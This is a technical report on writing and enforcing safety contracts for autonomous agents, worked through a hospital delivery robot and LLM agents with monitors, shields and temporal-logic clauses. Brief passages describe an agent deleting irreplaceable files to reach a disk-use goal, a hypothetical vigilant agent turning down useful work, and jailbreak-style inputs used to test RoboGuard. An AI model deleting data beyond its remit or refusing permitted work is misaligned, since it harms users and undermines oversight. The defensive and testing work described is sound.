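# Safety contracts for autonomous agents among people: how to write and enforce them

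## What a safety contract is

A safety contract is a precise statement of what an autonomous agent may never do and of what its designers assume about the people and things around it. Agents include machines that move, such as delivery robots and driverless cars, and programs that act through other software, such as a language-model assistant that books hotels and sends documents. More and more of them work in living environments, which are places where people live, work or move and which the agent does not control. Designers usually give an agent a goal, and the contract adds the limits it must respect while pursuing it, stated exactly enough for a computer to check.

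Like a commercial contract, a safety contract places obligations on both sides. The surroundings must stay within stated bounds, and as long as they do, the agent must keep its guarantee.

### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

Our example is a robot that carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. It travels at up to 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, and brakes at 2.0 m/s². It starts to brake 0.2 s after a person comes into its sensors' view. While moving, it must stay at least 0.4 m from any person, the clearance that *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) sets for a simulated warehouse robot whose route crosses a worker's path. At full speed, the hospital robot travels 0.2 m before it starts to brake and 0.25 m while braking, so it stops after 0.45 m and 0.7 s. It needs more room when people are walking towards it, and the section on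 assumptions about people calculates how much.

The agent is the whole robot, including its sensors, motors and software. The controller is the part that chooses the next action, and it may be a hand-written program, a learned one or a language model. Everything outside the robot is the environment, including patients, nurses, beds, doors and the floor. As the robot runs, it and its surroundings pass through a sequence of states (where the robot is, how fast it is going and where each person is), with the robot's actions in between. This sequence of states and actions is called a behaviour, or trace. Each delivery round produces one behaviour, and the same robot can produce a vast number of them because people cross its path differently every time.

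### The contract as a pair of sets

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) formally defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. The assumption A contains every behaviour in which the surroundings stay within the stated bounds. The guarantee G contains every behaviour in which the agent does what the contract requires of it. Representing a requirement as a set means collecting, in principle, every course of events that meets it.

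For the hospital robot, let A contain the behaviours in which nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. (The number is a placeholder for now.) Let G contain the behaviours in which, at every instant, the robot is either at rest or at least 0.4 m from everyone. Write M for the set of all behaviours the agent can produce. The agent conforms to the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

An agent conforms to the contract if every behaviour it can produce that satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. Equivalently, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where M is the set of all behaviours the agent can produce. A breach is a behaviour inside A but outside G, and a conforming agent cannot produce one. A hundred clean test runs do not establish conformance, because they only sample M.

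Three short traces show how the condition works.

A visitor comes out of a doorway 3.0 m ahead of the robot and walks towards it at 1.0 m/s. After 0.2 s the gap is 2.6 m and the robot starts to brake. It stops 1.85 m from her. She then walks past it at a distance of 0.2 m, which the contract allows because the robot is no longer moving.

A nurse is standing still by the wall, reading a chart, when the robot drives past him at 1.0 m/s with a gap of 0.3 m. The robot breaches the contract even though it touches nobody and delivers the medicine on time.

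A doctor runs round a corner 2.5 m ahead of the robot, heading towards it at 4.0 m/s. The robot brakes as hard as it can, but 0.43 s after she appears it is still moving at about 0.5 m/s, and the gap is 0.4 m and closing. If she had walked at 1.6 m/s, the same braking would have stopped the robot with 0.93 m between them.

| Trace | Assumption A | Guarantee G | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor walks up, robot stops | holds | holds | complies |
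| Nurse stands still, robot passes at 0.3 m | holds | fails | breach |
| Doctor runs, robot cannot stop in time | fails | fails | no breach |

In the case of the running doctor, the agent "owes nothing", as Damera and colleagues put it. That is uncomfortable, since she may well be hurt. But no machine with finite brakes can guarantee a clearance from people moving at any speed, so a provable guarantee has to exempt something. A lazy author can also use the exemption to make the contract easier to keep, by excluding more behaviours from the assumption. If the assumption A is empty, every agent conforms, including one that rams people. Theorists rule out that extreme with the very weak requirement that a contract be *compatible*, meaning that at least one environment satisfies its assumption.

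*Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) stipulates that components cannot constrain their environment, but a robot in a corridor can affect how people behave. This gap matters more among people than among machine parts. If the contract assumes that people walk, and the robot's warning siren makes them run, the robot's obligations no longer apply. Whoever writes the contract therefore has to check that nothing the robot does can make people violate the assumptions, A.

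### Safety, liveness and "at all times"

The robot must keep its distance at every instant, for as long as the hospital uses it. Verifying this is manageable, though it may sound impossible, because of the kind of property it is. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard account of these kinds of property.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a set P of behaviours is a safety property if, for every behaviour σ outside P, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ lies in P. So the bad thing happens at a definite point, and nothing later can undo it. For example, a recording that stops at the instant the robot passes 0.3 m from the nurse is enough to prove the violation.

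A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of steps has at least one continuation inside P. "The medicine eventually reaches the ward" is a liveness property because, however long the robot has stood in the lift, it may still arrive, so no finite recording can refute the claim. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. "The medicine reaches the ward within ten minutes" is violated for good if the medicine has not arrived when the ten minutes are up. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Keep clear of people until you reach the ward, and do reach it" combines the safety property of keeping clear of people until arrival with the liveness property of eventually arriving.

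A program can enforce a safety property "at all times" by checking each action before it runs. By definition, if a behaviour violates a safety property, some finite prefix of it shows the violation. A behaviour with no such prefix therefore satisfies the property forever. Before each action, the program needs to establish only that the record so far contains no violation and that the action will not introduce one.

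Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor that watches a system's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can't observe future steps, so it can't determine whether something good that hasn't happened yet still will.

Not every safety property is enforceable, though. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One example is the rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because the violation happens when the clock ticks past the deadline, and a monitor can't stop the clock. Similarly, a robot can observe a person's footstep but not prevent it.

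The robot's momentum sets a similar limit. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s in a corridor too narrow to swerve in, and a patient is standing 0.8 m straight ahead. The clearance is still twice the 0.4 m that the clause requires. But the robot needs 0.45 m to stop, so it will still be moving when the gap falls below 0.4 m, whatever the controller does. Step-by-step enforcement works only if each check covers both the current distance and any violation the next step would make unavoidable.

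Even when A and G are both safety properties, the combined condition "in G or outside A" need not be one. Suppose the robot breaks the guarantee at 9:00 by passing the nurse at 0.3 m, and at 9:40 somebody breaks the assumption by sprinting down the corridor. The behaviour over the whole round then lies outside A, so it satisfies the combined condition despite the earlier pass. No violation would ever be final under this condition, because the assumption could still fail later.

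Damera and colleagues fix this by reading the contract tick by tick. A failure counts against a component if its assumption held at every tick up to and including the one that decides the failure. The nine o'clock pass then remains a breach whatever happens later, and the contract as a whole is a safety property again. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a monitor for language-model agents that likewise reports, during the run, whether the assumption has permanently failed, the guarantee has permanently failed, or neither has happened yet. From here on, this report uses "breach" in the tick-by-tick sense.

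A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the hospital contract, because safety properties only rule out behaviours. As Schneider points out, ruling out more executions never violates such a property, even if the policy permits no executions at all.

The requirement to be useful has to come from outside the safety clauses, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states it separately. In its sample contract, a family's software agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. Three clauses must hold at every instant: spending commitments stay within 2,000 euros, the passport goes only to the designated consulate, and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The separate goal is three booked nights and a granted visa, and meeting it releases a 300-euro payment held in escrow. An agent that books nothing keeps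 every clause but doesn't get paid.

### Where the term comes from

The contract metaphor entered computing in the 1980s with *design by contract*, a method Bertrand Meyer developed alongside his programming language Eiffel. Each routine in a program has a precondition, which the code calling it must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine then ensures. For example, a square-root routine may require a non-negative number and ensure that its result, squared, equals that number. An invariant is a condition that must still hold after every call. The underlying logic goes back to Tony Hoare's 1969 work on proving programs correct.

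Preconditions and postconditions suit a function call that starts, computes and returns. They work less well for a brake controller, which runs continuously alongside other components that it depends on and that depend on it. Researchers in formal verification began working on this problem around 1990. Much of the difficulty was that each component's guarantee depended on another's, which made the reasoning circular.

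The version with sets of behaviours followed in 2007 from a European project called SPEEDS. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers were buying whole subsystems from suppliers and finding errors late, when they put the pieces together. Benveniste and colleagues therefore wanted a precise division of responsibility between the firms, backed by clean mathematics. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) is the long reference work on the theory.

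"Safety contract" first had a narrower meaning, tied to component failures. *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, by Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues, defines it as a contract about behaviour linked to the mitigation of a hazard. In the paper's example, an aircraft's wheel brakes must respond to the pedal within 10 milliseconds. The contract guarantees this, assuming that the hydraulics take at most 4 ms, the control unit 4 ms, the communication between them 0.1 ms and the emergency mode 1 ms, on a particular processor and compiler. These assumptions cover only the machine, not people.

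Assumptions do appear once the contract covers a whole agent. *Counterexample‑Guided Safety Contracts for Autonomous Driving* (DeCastro, Liebenwein and colleagues, 2018) constructs sets of safety contracts as design requirements for a car's controller, with probabilistic models of the surrounding traffic serving as the assumption. Xiao and colleagues apply the pair (A, G), an assumption and a guarantee, directly to an agent built on a language model, whose behaviours are the sequences of tool calls it can make. In one of their examples, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

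The field has no single agreed definition, and recent authors use the word for quite different objects:

- Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, mean something close to the enforcing machinery: the software around a model that blocks dangerous actions and refuses to accept a task as finished without hard evidence.
- *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) has a contract of five parts, among them a class of acceptable outcomes and a procedure for grading what the agent did.
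- In *Agent Contracts* (2026) the contract has seven parts and mainly limits resources, time and quality.
- In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it is a list of local obligations, one for each agent in a group.
- *Rules of the Road*, on autonomous vehicles, uses "behavioral contract" for explicit assumptions about how all the agents in traffic make decisions, and derives progress from them as well as safety.

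Some of the disagreement is about substance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that design by contract does not carry over directly to agents that follow natural-language instructions, because prompts take the place of typed interfaces and execution is random. The framework it builds on therefore replaces yes-or-no satisfaction with probabilistic satisfaction. The point about prompts is fair, and it is a reason to write clauses about actions and states, which a program can check, rather than about what the agent was told. Randomness is less of an obstacle than it looks, because checking every action before it runs can keep all of the agent's possible behaviours within the guarantee, however erratic the controller is.

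In the sections that follow, a safety contract is a pair (A, G) for a whole agent, where the guarantee G is made up of safety clauses, and a behaviour either breaches the contract or does not. Unlike definitions such as that of Ng and colleagues, this one keeps the contract separate from the equipment that enforces it. Without that separation, it would be hard to ask whether the equipment enforces the contract.

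### Stating, checking and enforcing

A safety contract involves three jobs, and success at one helps little with the others. People often speak of "having a safety contract" as though writing one were enough.

*Stating the contract* means finding the right clauses and assumptions and writing them down exactly. Eiffel Software's introduction to design by contract, *Building bug-free O-O software*, argues that a purpose has little chance of being achieved unless it is stated, though stating it is not enough. Mistakes at this stage are also the hardest to catch later. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforcing the clauses cannot repair a contract with the wrong content. If the hospital's engineers measured the 0.4 m from the centre of a robot that is 0.6 m wide, its side could pass 0.1 m from a patient even with flawless enforcement.

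*Checking that the contract can be kept* is a mathematical problem involving the contract and the physics. A contract is realizable if some controller can keep it in every environment the assumption allows, knowing only what has happened so far. This is easy to confuse with consistency, a weaker property that requires only that at least one behaviour satisfies the contract. Suppose the hospital finds its robot too timid and adds a clause requiring it to travel at its full 1.0 m/s in an empty corridor and not slow down until somebody is within 1.0 m. The contract is consistent, because the robot can satisfy it when nobody approaches. But a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 m during the 0.7 s the robot takes to stop, and the robot covers another 0.45 m. Together they close 1.57 m, when they can close only 0.6 m before breaching the required clearance, so no controller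 can keep both clauses.

Damera and colleagues encountered a milder case of this. One condition on their warehouse robot limited how fast it could have been turning during the two seconds before a stop. A controller can meet this condition by always turning slowly, even though the condition seems to require knowing about stops in advance.

*Making the controller keep the contract* is an engineering problem. One way is to prove that a particular controller conforms, which is difficult when the controller is a large neural network. Another is to leave the controller unchanged and add an enforcer that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. An enforcer computed automatically from the contract and a model of the world is called a shield. In the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent must attach to every tool call a proof that the call keeps the contract's clauses, and a small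 trusted program runs the call only if the proof is correct. The robot that passed the nurse at 0.3 m had a sensible contract that a controller could have kept, but it had no enforcer to check the controller's commands before they reached the wheels.

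## Turning hazards and rules into formal clauses

A hospital that buys a delivery robot already has rules for it, in sentences such as "don't bump into patients", "ask before you go in" and "be careful around children". None of these is a clause yet, because no program can decide from a recording whether the robot was careful. Getting from the sentence to the clause takes five steps:

1. List the hazards, meaning everything about the robot that could hurt someone.
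2. For each hazard, choose an event to forbid.
3. Define every word of the rule by something the robot can measure.
4. Write the clause in a formal language.
5. Run the clause on behaviours that people have already judged good or bad, and correct it where it disagrees with them.

*Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Mallozzi, 2021) states the aim as S, E ⊨ R. The specification S (here, the clauses) and the assumptions E about the environment must together logically imply the requirement R, which is what people wanted. R starts out as a sentence in ordinary language, and a computer can check the implication only after somebody has formalized R. The fifth step therefore compares the clause directly with people's judgement.

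### Choosing the event to forbid

*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Its headings make a usable checklist for the hospital robot: batteries, the robot's shape, tipping over while carrying a load, collisions, navigation errors, people who fail to notice the robot, riding in lifts, and the robot's own decisions.

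A clause should forbid an event that comes before the harm and that the robot can detect and prevent. A robot couldn't follow a clause against breaking a patient's hip in a collision, because it can't see a fracture and would learn of it too late. Forbidding contact is better, but somebody could break that clause harmlessly by leaning on a stationary robot, and a robot moving at full speed 5 cm from a patient can no longer avoid her. The hospital's clause therefore forbids moving within 0.4 m of a person. This earlier limit also forbids many passes at 0.3 m that would have hurt nobody.

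Engineers look for the causes of a forbidden event with a fault tree. They write the event at the top and, beneath it, the conditions that could bring it about, joined by OR where any one is enough and by AND where it takes all of them. Then they break down each condition in the same way. Suppose the robot has a backup brake that engages if the main one fails. A small tree for the clearance clause looks like this:

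too close while moving ← person seen late OR robot too fast OR person too fast OR (main brake fails AND backup brake fails)

Sljivo and colleagues derive contracts from such trees by a fixed procedure. They negate the event at the top to get the guarantee, look for assumptions among the conditions in the same branch, and swap the connectives, so that AND in the tree becomes OR in the contract. For the robot, this gives:

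person seen in time AND robot at most 1.0 m/s AND person at most 1.6 m/s AND (main brake works OR backup brake works)

If the tree is right, the robot keeps its distance whenever this condition holds. The limit on the person's speed goes into the assumption A because the robot cannot control how fast the person moves. The other conditions concern the robot, and its builders have to make them true.

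The tree can also be used to check that the contract is complete. Sljivo and colleagues propose that the contract must cover every condition under the forbidden event, either directly or through the conditions below it. If an assumption in the contract matches nothing in the tree, one of the two needs revising. In their aircraft brake example, they added a watchdog timer that triggers the emergency brake if no command arrives within 9 ms. This changed the tree, so the old contract was no longer complete. The revised contract allows two ways of braking within 10 ms: the normal components respond on time, or the timer runs out at 9 ms and the emergency brake takes at most 1 ms more.

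Passing this check shows only that the contract matches the tree. The tree above has no entry for a wet floor. If a freshly mopped corridor halves the robot's braking to 1.0 m/s², the robot needs 0.7 m to stop instead of 0.45 m, and a contract that passed the check no longer protects people. Sljivo and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where causal analysis missed an assumption. Its engineers reused software from the previous rocket that was needed only until lift-off. They left it running during the flight, and it caused an arithmetic error that rebooted a processor.

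### What robot standards supply

A clause author can start from ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots. It has an annex of significant hazards and a catalogue of safety functions, several of which amount to clauses with a number left to fill in. For example, speed limit monitoring is v ≤ v_max, and there are similar limits on stopping time and stopping distance. Speed and separation monitoring governs the robot's distance from people with a formula that depends on how fast they walk. The 2025 edition also incorporates requirements for robots that work alongside people, which ISO used to publish separately.

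The hospital can borrow these ideas but can't apply the standard as is. ISO wrote the 10218 series for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. The scope of the series also excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public.

ISO 13482 is the standard for service robots. Its 2024 draft excludes robots faster than 20 km/h, medical devices and driverless industrial trucks, so it probably covers the hospital robot, unless the robot is classed as a medical device or a truck. By June 2026, a final draft to replace the 2014 edition was in ISO's approval phase.

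The 2024 draft has requirements on collisions, speed control, stopping and autonomous decisions, but an author can't copy all of its terms into a clause. "Hazardous speed", for instance, means a speed that creates an unacceptable risk, so the actual limit has to come from a risk assessment of the particular robot. For the speed at which parts of the human body approach a machine, ISO refers to an older standard, and a footnote requires users to consider whether that standard's figures suit elderly people and children, both common in hospitals. ISO also limits the draft mainly to human safety, so a rule about entering patients' rooms has to come from the hospital.

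### Clauses that outrank the goal

A safety clause protects nobody if the robot may drop it whenever it is running late. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) works out which conditions should override an agent's goal and which should give way to it. It starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of its scenarios, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

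They proposed two kinds of condition. Dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make C false at any point in its plan. Formally, if C holds in the starting state s₀, it must hold in every later state s₁, …, sₙ. The weaker condition, restore(C), requires that if C holds in s₀, it holds again in the final state sₙ, unless the goal requires C to be false. A dont-disturb condition therefore takes priority over the goal, which takes priority over a restore condition. For the hospital robot, keeping clear of people comes before delivering the medicine, and delivering the medicine comes before closing the ward door behind it. Only dont-disturb conditions belong in the guarantee of a safety contract.

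A planner need not abandon a plan because one of its actions threatens a condition. Suppose the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a file called paper.tex. If the deletion violated the condition only in some circumstances, the planner could avoid those circumstances. It can also add a step that keeps the condition true, such as copying the file to tape first. If neither approach works, it must reject the deletion and look for another way to reach the goal.

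Conditions like these never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Conflicts arise once a clause requires the agent to act. For example, "leave the lift within 10 s of a fire alarm" and "keep 0.4 m from people while moving" conflict when a visitor is standing in the lift doorway. Somebody has to rank them, and it is simplest to write the ranking into the clause itself: "leave the lift within 10 s of a fire alarm, unless a person is in the way".

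Both definitions use the starting state as the reference point, so the agent has no duty to repair what was already wrong. This is sensible, since a delivery robot shouldn't have to fix every problem in a hospital. But it depends on the assumption, which Weld and Etzioni state explicitly, that only the agent's own actions change anything. Suppose a bed is blocking a fire exit when the robot sets out. "The exit is clear" is already false, so the robot may park there too. When a porter wheels the bed away, the robot is still blocking the exit but has violated nothing, so clauses for agents that work among people have to refer to the current state.

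The second half of Asimov's law, on harm through inaction, is harder to turn into a clause. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself. They suggest adding a term to each condition that names whose actions it covers. But they warn that a vigilant agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while they are still working, which users would probably find extremely annoying. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

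An agent can usually comply with a clause that forbids one of its own actions, but no controller could guarantee that "no patient falls in the corridor", because whether a patient falls depends mostly on the patient. A narrower duty, such as calling a nurse within 5 s of detecting a person on the floor, is feasible if the robot can sense the trigger and carry out the response.

### Three clauses written out

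The clearance clause is the easiest to formalize. Let d be the shortest horizontal distance between the outline of the robot, including its load, and any part of any person. Let v be the robot's speed in m/s, with anything below 0.01 counting as rest. The clause is

□(v < 0.01 ∨ d ≥ 0.4)

where □ means "at every instant" and ∨ means "or". A condition that must hold in each state taken by itself is an invariant. A program can check it from the current state alone, with no memory. For the same reason, an invariant on the robot's position and speed can't express rules about what happened earlier. A snapshot of the robot in a patient's room doesn't show whether anyone let it in.

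Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, adds operators for order in time. Let *in* mean that the robot is in the patient's room, and let *ok* mean that a nurse is giving permission at that moment by pressing a button. "Do not enter until permission is given" becomes

¬in W ok

where ¬ means "not". The operator W, or "weak until", requires the left side to hold until the right side first becomes true, or for ever if it never does.

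Two other formulas look just as good. LTL also has a strong until, written U, which adds that permission must eventually come. And a catalogue of specification patterns that Mallozzi draws on renders "e holds before r" as ◇r → (e U r), where ◇ means "eventually". Four simple behaviours separate the three:

| Behaviour | ¬in U ok | ¬in W ok | ◇ok → (¬in U ok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse gives permission, robot enters | kept | kept | kept |
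| No permission, robot stays out | broken | kept | kept |
| Robot enters, permission never comes | broken | broken | kept |
| Robot enters, permission comes later | broken | broken | broken |

Weak until is the only one of the three that matches the hospital's rule. Under strong until, the robot violates the clause if a nurse never answers. The catalogue's pattern lets the robot drive into any room for which nobody ever gives permission. In the last row, that pattern is violated for certain only when the nurse presses the button, which an enforcer on the robot can't prevent.

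To monitor the clause, a program converts it into an automaton, which is always in one of a few states and updates its state at each step. The automaton for this clause starts in a state called Waiting. When *ok* becomes true, it moves to Permitted and stays there. If *in* becomes true first, it moves to Bad and stays there. With the automaton's state added to the system's state, the rule about order becomes an invariant that the automaton is never in Bad.

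*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method for "safe" LTL, a part of the language that expresses only safety properties. The method builds an automaton that accepts exactly the violating records, then swaps its accepting and rejecting states.

Replaying a longer stretch of the robot's work exposes a fault in the hospital's clause. A nurse gives permission on Monday morning and the automaton stays in Permitted. At three on Tuesday morning the robot enters the room of a sleeping patient, and the clause still holds. Permission has to lapse when the robot leaves:

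(¬in W ok) ∧ □((in ∧ ○¬in) → ○(¬in W ok))

Here ∧ means "and", and ○ means "at the next step". The automaton gains a fourth state, Inside. It returns from Inside to Waiting when the robot comes out.

LTL handles order and repetition well, but it can't express elapsed time or quantities. A step can last a millisecond or an hour, and a distance can appear in a formula only as a yes-or-no fact such as "closer than 0.4 m".

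Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities over real time. Take "slow down within 0.5 s of seeing a child", and define "slow" as at most 0.5 m/s:

□(child → ◇[0, 0.5] (v ≤ 0.5))

Besides a verdict, STL gives a signed margin, which is positive if the behaviour keeps the clause and negative if it breaks it. At a single instant, the margin of v ≤ 0.5 is 0.5 − v. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its time window, and "always" takes the smallest. Suppose a child steps out of a doorway while the robot is travelling at 1.0 m/s. As before, the robot starts to brake after 0.2 s:

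| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v (m/s) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 − v | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The largest value is +0.1 m/s, so the robot narrowly satisfies the clause. On the wet floor it would still be travelling at 0.7 m/s after half a second, giving a margin of −0.2 m/s. The margin also shows when a clause is too strict. If the hospital had defined "slow" as 0.3 m/s, even full braking would give a margin of −0.1 m/s. The robot could then satisfy the clause only by staying below 0.9 m/s wherever a child might appear.

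Unfortunately, the formula also accepts a robot that dips to 0.4 m/s, surges to 0.8 m/s and dips again every 0.4 s. It always has a slow moment within the next half-second, so its margin is +0.1 as well. The hospital meant that the robot should be slow by then and stay slow for a while:

□(child → □[0.5, 3] (v ≤ 0.5))

The surging robot now has a margin of −0.3.

When a contract has several clauses, their margins may be in different units. Someone must decide how to scale speeds against distances before taking the smaller of 0.1 m/s and 0.2 m. A larger margin also doesn't necessarily mean less harm, and standard STL doesn't express probabilities. Engineers use differential dynamic logic for proofs about continuous motion itself. Software agents can use temporal clauses too, with tool calls in place of movements.

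### Language models as translators

Few hospitals employ anyone who writes temporal logic, but language models can translate English into it. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system. A person states the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formulas. An automaton then blocks any action that would violate a constraint. The robot's planner, also a language model, receives an explanation of the violation and tries again.

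The tests used simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. A planner that only had the constraints in its instructions obeyed them in 56% of runs. With the automaton and unchecked translations, the figure was 84% in tasks about moving between rooms and 94% in tasks that also involved handling objects. With checked formulas, it was 100% in both. The 100% is nearly guaranteed, because the automaton blocks whatever the formulas forbid. The 84% and 94% better reflect how well language models translate constraints, since the failures come from mistranslations.

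Even a plausible translation can add a requirement that the original rule didn't contain. In one example from Yang and colleagues, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes a formula with strong until, which also requires the robot to put the fish in the fridge eventually.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a language model writes the clauses instead of an expert. RoboGuard starts with a few general rules, such as to harm nobody and to avoid hazardous areas. While the robot works, the model writes LTL clauses from these rules and the robot's current map, which is a graph of places and objects. If region 4 holds a chemical spill, "avoid hazardous areas" becomes "never go to region 4". When the robot discovers a person who wasn't on the map, the model writes a new clause to protect them.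 RoboGuard then converts the clauses into an automaton and checks the robot's proposed plan against it, and a plan that fails does not go ahead.

In simulation, with inputs designed to make the planner misbehave, the execution of unsafe plans fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%. The robot still carried out all the harmless tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan is always safe according to the clauses, whatever plan the robot proposes. The failures came from the language model writing the wrong clauses, which the theorem doesn't cover. In some tests, for example, the model needed to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the model had to write clauses without first reasoning through the rules step by step, unsafe executions in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

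Both systems used models that are now several generations old. Current ones probably translate better, but the choice between the two designs remains. Yang and colleagues have a person read every clause before the robot starts. RoboGuard can handle places nobody foresaw, but it enforces clauses that nobody has read. The hospital could reasonably fix the clearance clause in advance and let a model ground only the rules about places. RoboGuard's clauses are about actions such as going to a region, and Ravichandran and colleagues themselves warn that LTL may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety.

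Another approach is to learn the specification from examples, as Watanabe and colleagues do for tasks. They arrange recorded demonstrations in a tree and merge similar states until a compact automaton remains, with probabilities that reflect the demonstrators' preferences. Because merging generalizes beyond the recordings, it can admit unsafe behaviour. To prevent this, they supply the safety clause themselves and merge two states only if both correspond to the same state of the clause's automaton, so the learned task never includes a violation.

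A person still supplies the safety clause in this method. Demonstrations of good work alone could hardly provide it. A porter who stays out of the isolation ward in fifty recordings may have orders to keep out, or may have had no deliveries there.

### How clauses go wrong

A clause can be vacuously true, which means that it holds only because its condition never arises. A robot whose vision software has no category for children always satisfies the child clause, because it never detects a child. A tester can check for this by replacing "v ≤ 0.5" with something impossible and running the recordings again. If the clause still passes, no recording ever triggered it. Experts also write vacuous clauses by mistake. Weld and Etzioni offer dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) as a legitimate order to leave P as it is. Read literally, their definition makes this order require nothing, because "P and not P" never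 holds in the starting state and so can't be disturbed.

Undefined terms are harder to spot, because everyone thinks they know what the word means. If the robot classifies anyone under 1.4 m as a child, it slows down for a woman in a wheelchair but not for a tall eleven-year-old boy. A simple test is to have two nurses label the same recordings separately and see where they disagree. It also helps to check that each word of the clause can be traced to a sensor reading, which would rule out "hazardous speed".

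A solver can find some conflicts between clauses by checking their consistency, which is Mallozzi's criterion. But consistent clauses can still conflict in particular circumstances, as the full-speed and clearance clauses did. "Never stop in front of a fire door" and "stop when a person is within 1 m" are compatible until somebody stands near the robot at a fire door, so the tester has to add that situation before the solver will report a contradiction. Clauses can also conflict with the task. In three trials on a physical robot, Yang and colleagues set tasks that contradicted the constraints. Their system detected the contradiction and stopped, while planners without the automaton attempted the task and broke the constraints.

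The hardest fault to find is a measurable proxy that misses the harm, because the formula contains no error. If the robot measures distance with a laser scanner 20 cm above the floor, it detects the legs of a bed but not a patient's arm hanging over the edge. Or the robot stops in the middle of the corridor, exactly as the clearance clause requires, and an old man with a walking frame falls while trying to get round it. Neither case breaches the contract. To find such faults, the hospital has to collect reports of injuries, near misses and complaints, and check which clause each incident broke. If an incident broke none, a clause is missing or measures the wrong thing.

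## Stating what the contract assumes about people

As the example of the running doctor showed, a robot that needs time to stop can't keep its clearance from people who may move at any speed. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, note that a robot often can't meet the requirement "never collide", because other agents may try to cause a collision. People can even walk into a robot that is standing still.

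A guarantee for a moving robot has to assume some limit on human movement. That limit determines how fast the robot can drive and who is likely to get hurt if the limit is wrong.

### How much room a walking person needs

Take a person walking straight towards the robot at speed h. The robot is driving at speed v, starts to brake a time t after the person comes into view, and brakes at a rate b. It travels vt before it starts to brake and v²/(2b) while braking. The braking takes a time v/b, and the person keeps walking throughout, covering h(t + v/b). When the robot comes to rest, the gap must still be at least the clearance c. So when the person comes into view, the gap must be at least

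h(t + v/b) + vt + v²/(2b) + c

For the hospital robot, t = 0.2 s, v = 1.0 m/s, b = 2.0 m/s² and c = 0.4 m. If people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, the robot and a person approaching it can together cover 1.57 m before the robot stops, so it needs a distance of 1.97 m, including the clearance c. If people may jog at 3.2 m/s, it needs 3.09 m.

The robot can't choose how far away people first appear, since they come out of doorways and round corners. If the contract assumes faster people, the robot has to drive more slowly wherever its view is short:

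| Assumed speed of people | Gap needed at 1.0 m/s | Robot's top speed if people appear 1.97 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s (brisk walk) | 1.97 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.0 m/s (a hand reaching out) | 2.25 m | 0.83 m/s |
| 3.2 m/s (jog) | 3.09 m | 0.48 m/s |
| 4.0 m/s (the running doctor) | 3.65 m | 0.34 m/s |
| 12 m/s (a champion sprinter) | 9.25 m | 0 |

ISO's specification for robots that work alongside people, ISO/TS 15066, contains nearly the same sum. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) explain its terms in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*. The first three are the distance the person covers, the distance the robot travels during its reaction time, and the robot's stopping distance, which total 1.57 m for the hospital robot. The other three are allowances for how far a hand or foot can get into the sensors' field before they detect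 it, for error in measuring the person's position, and for error in measuring the robot's. The hospital's 0.4 m is a separate requirement on top of these, since ISO's sum is meant only to stop the robot before contact.

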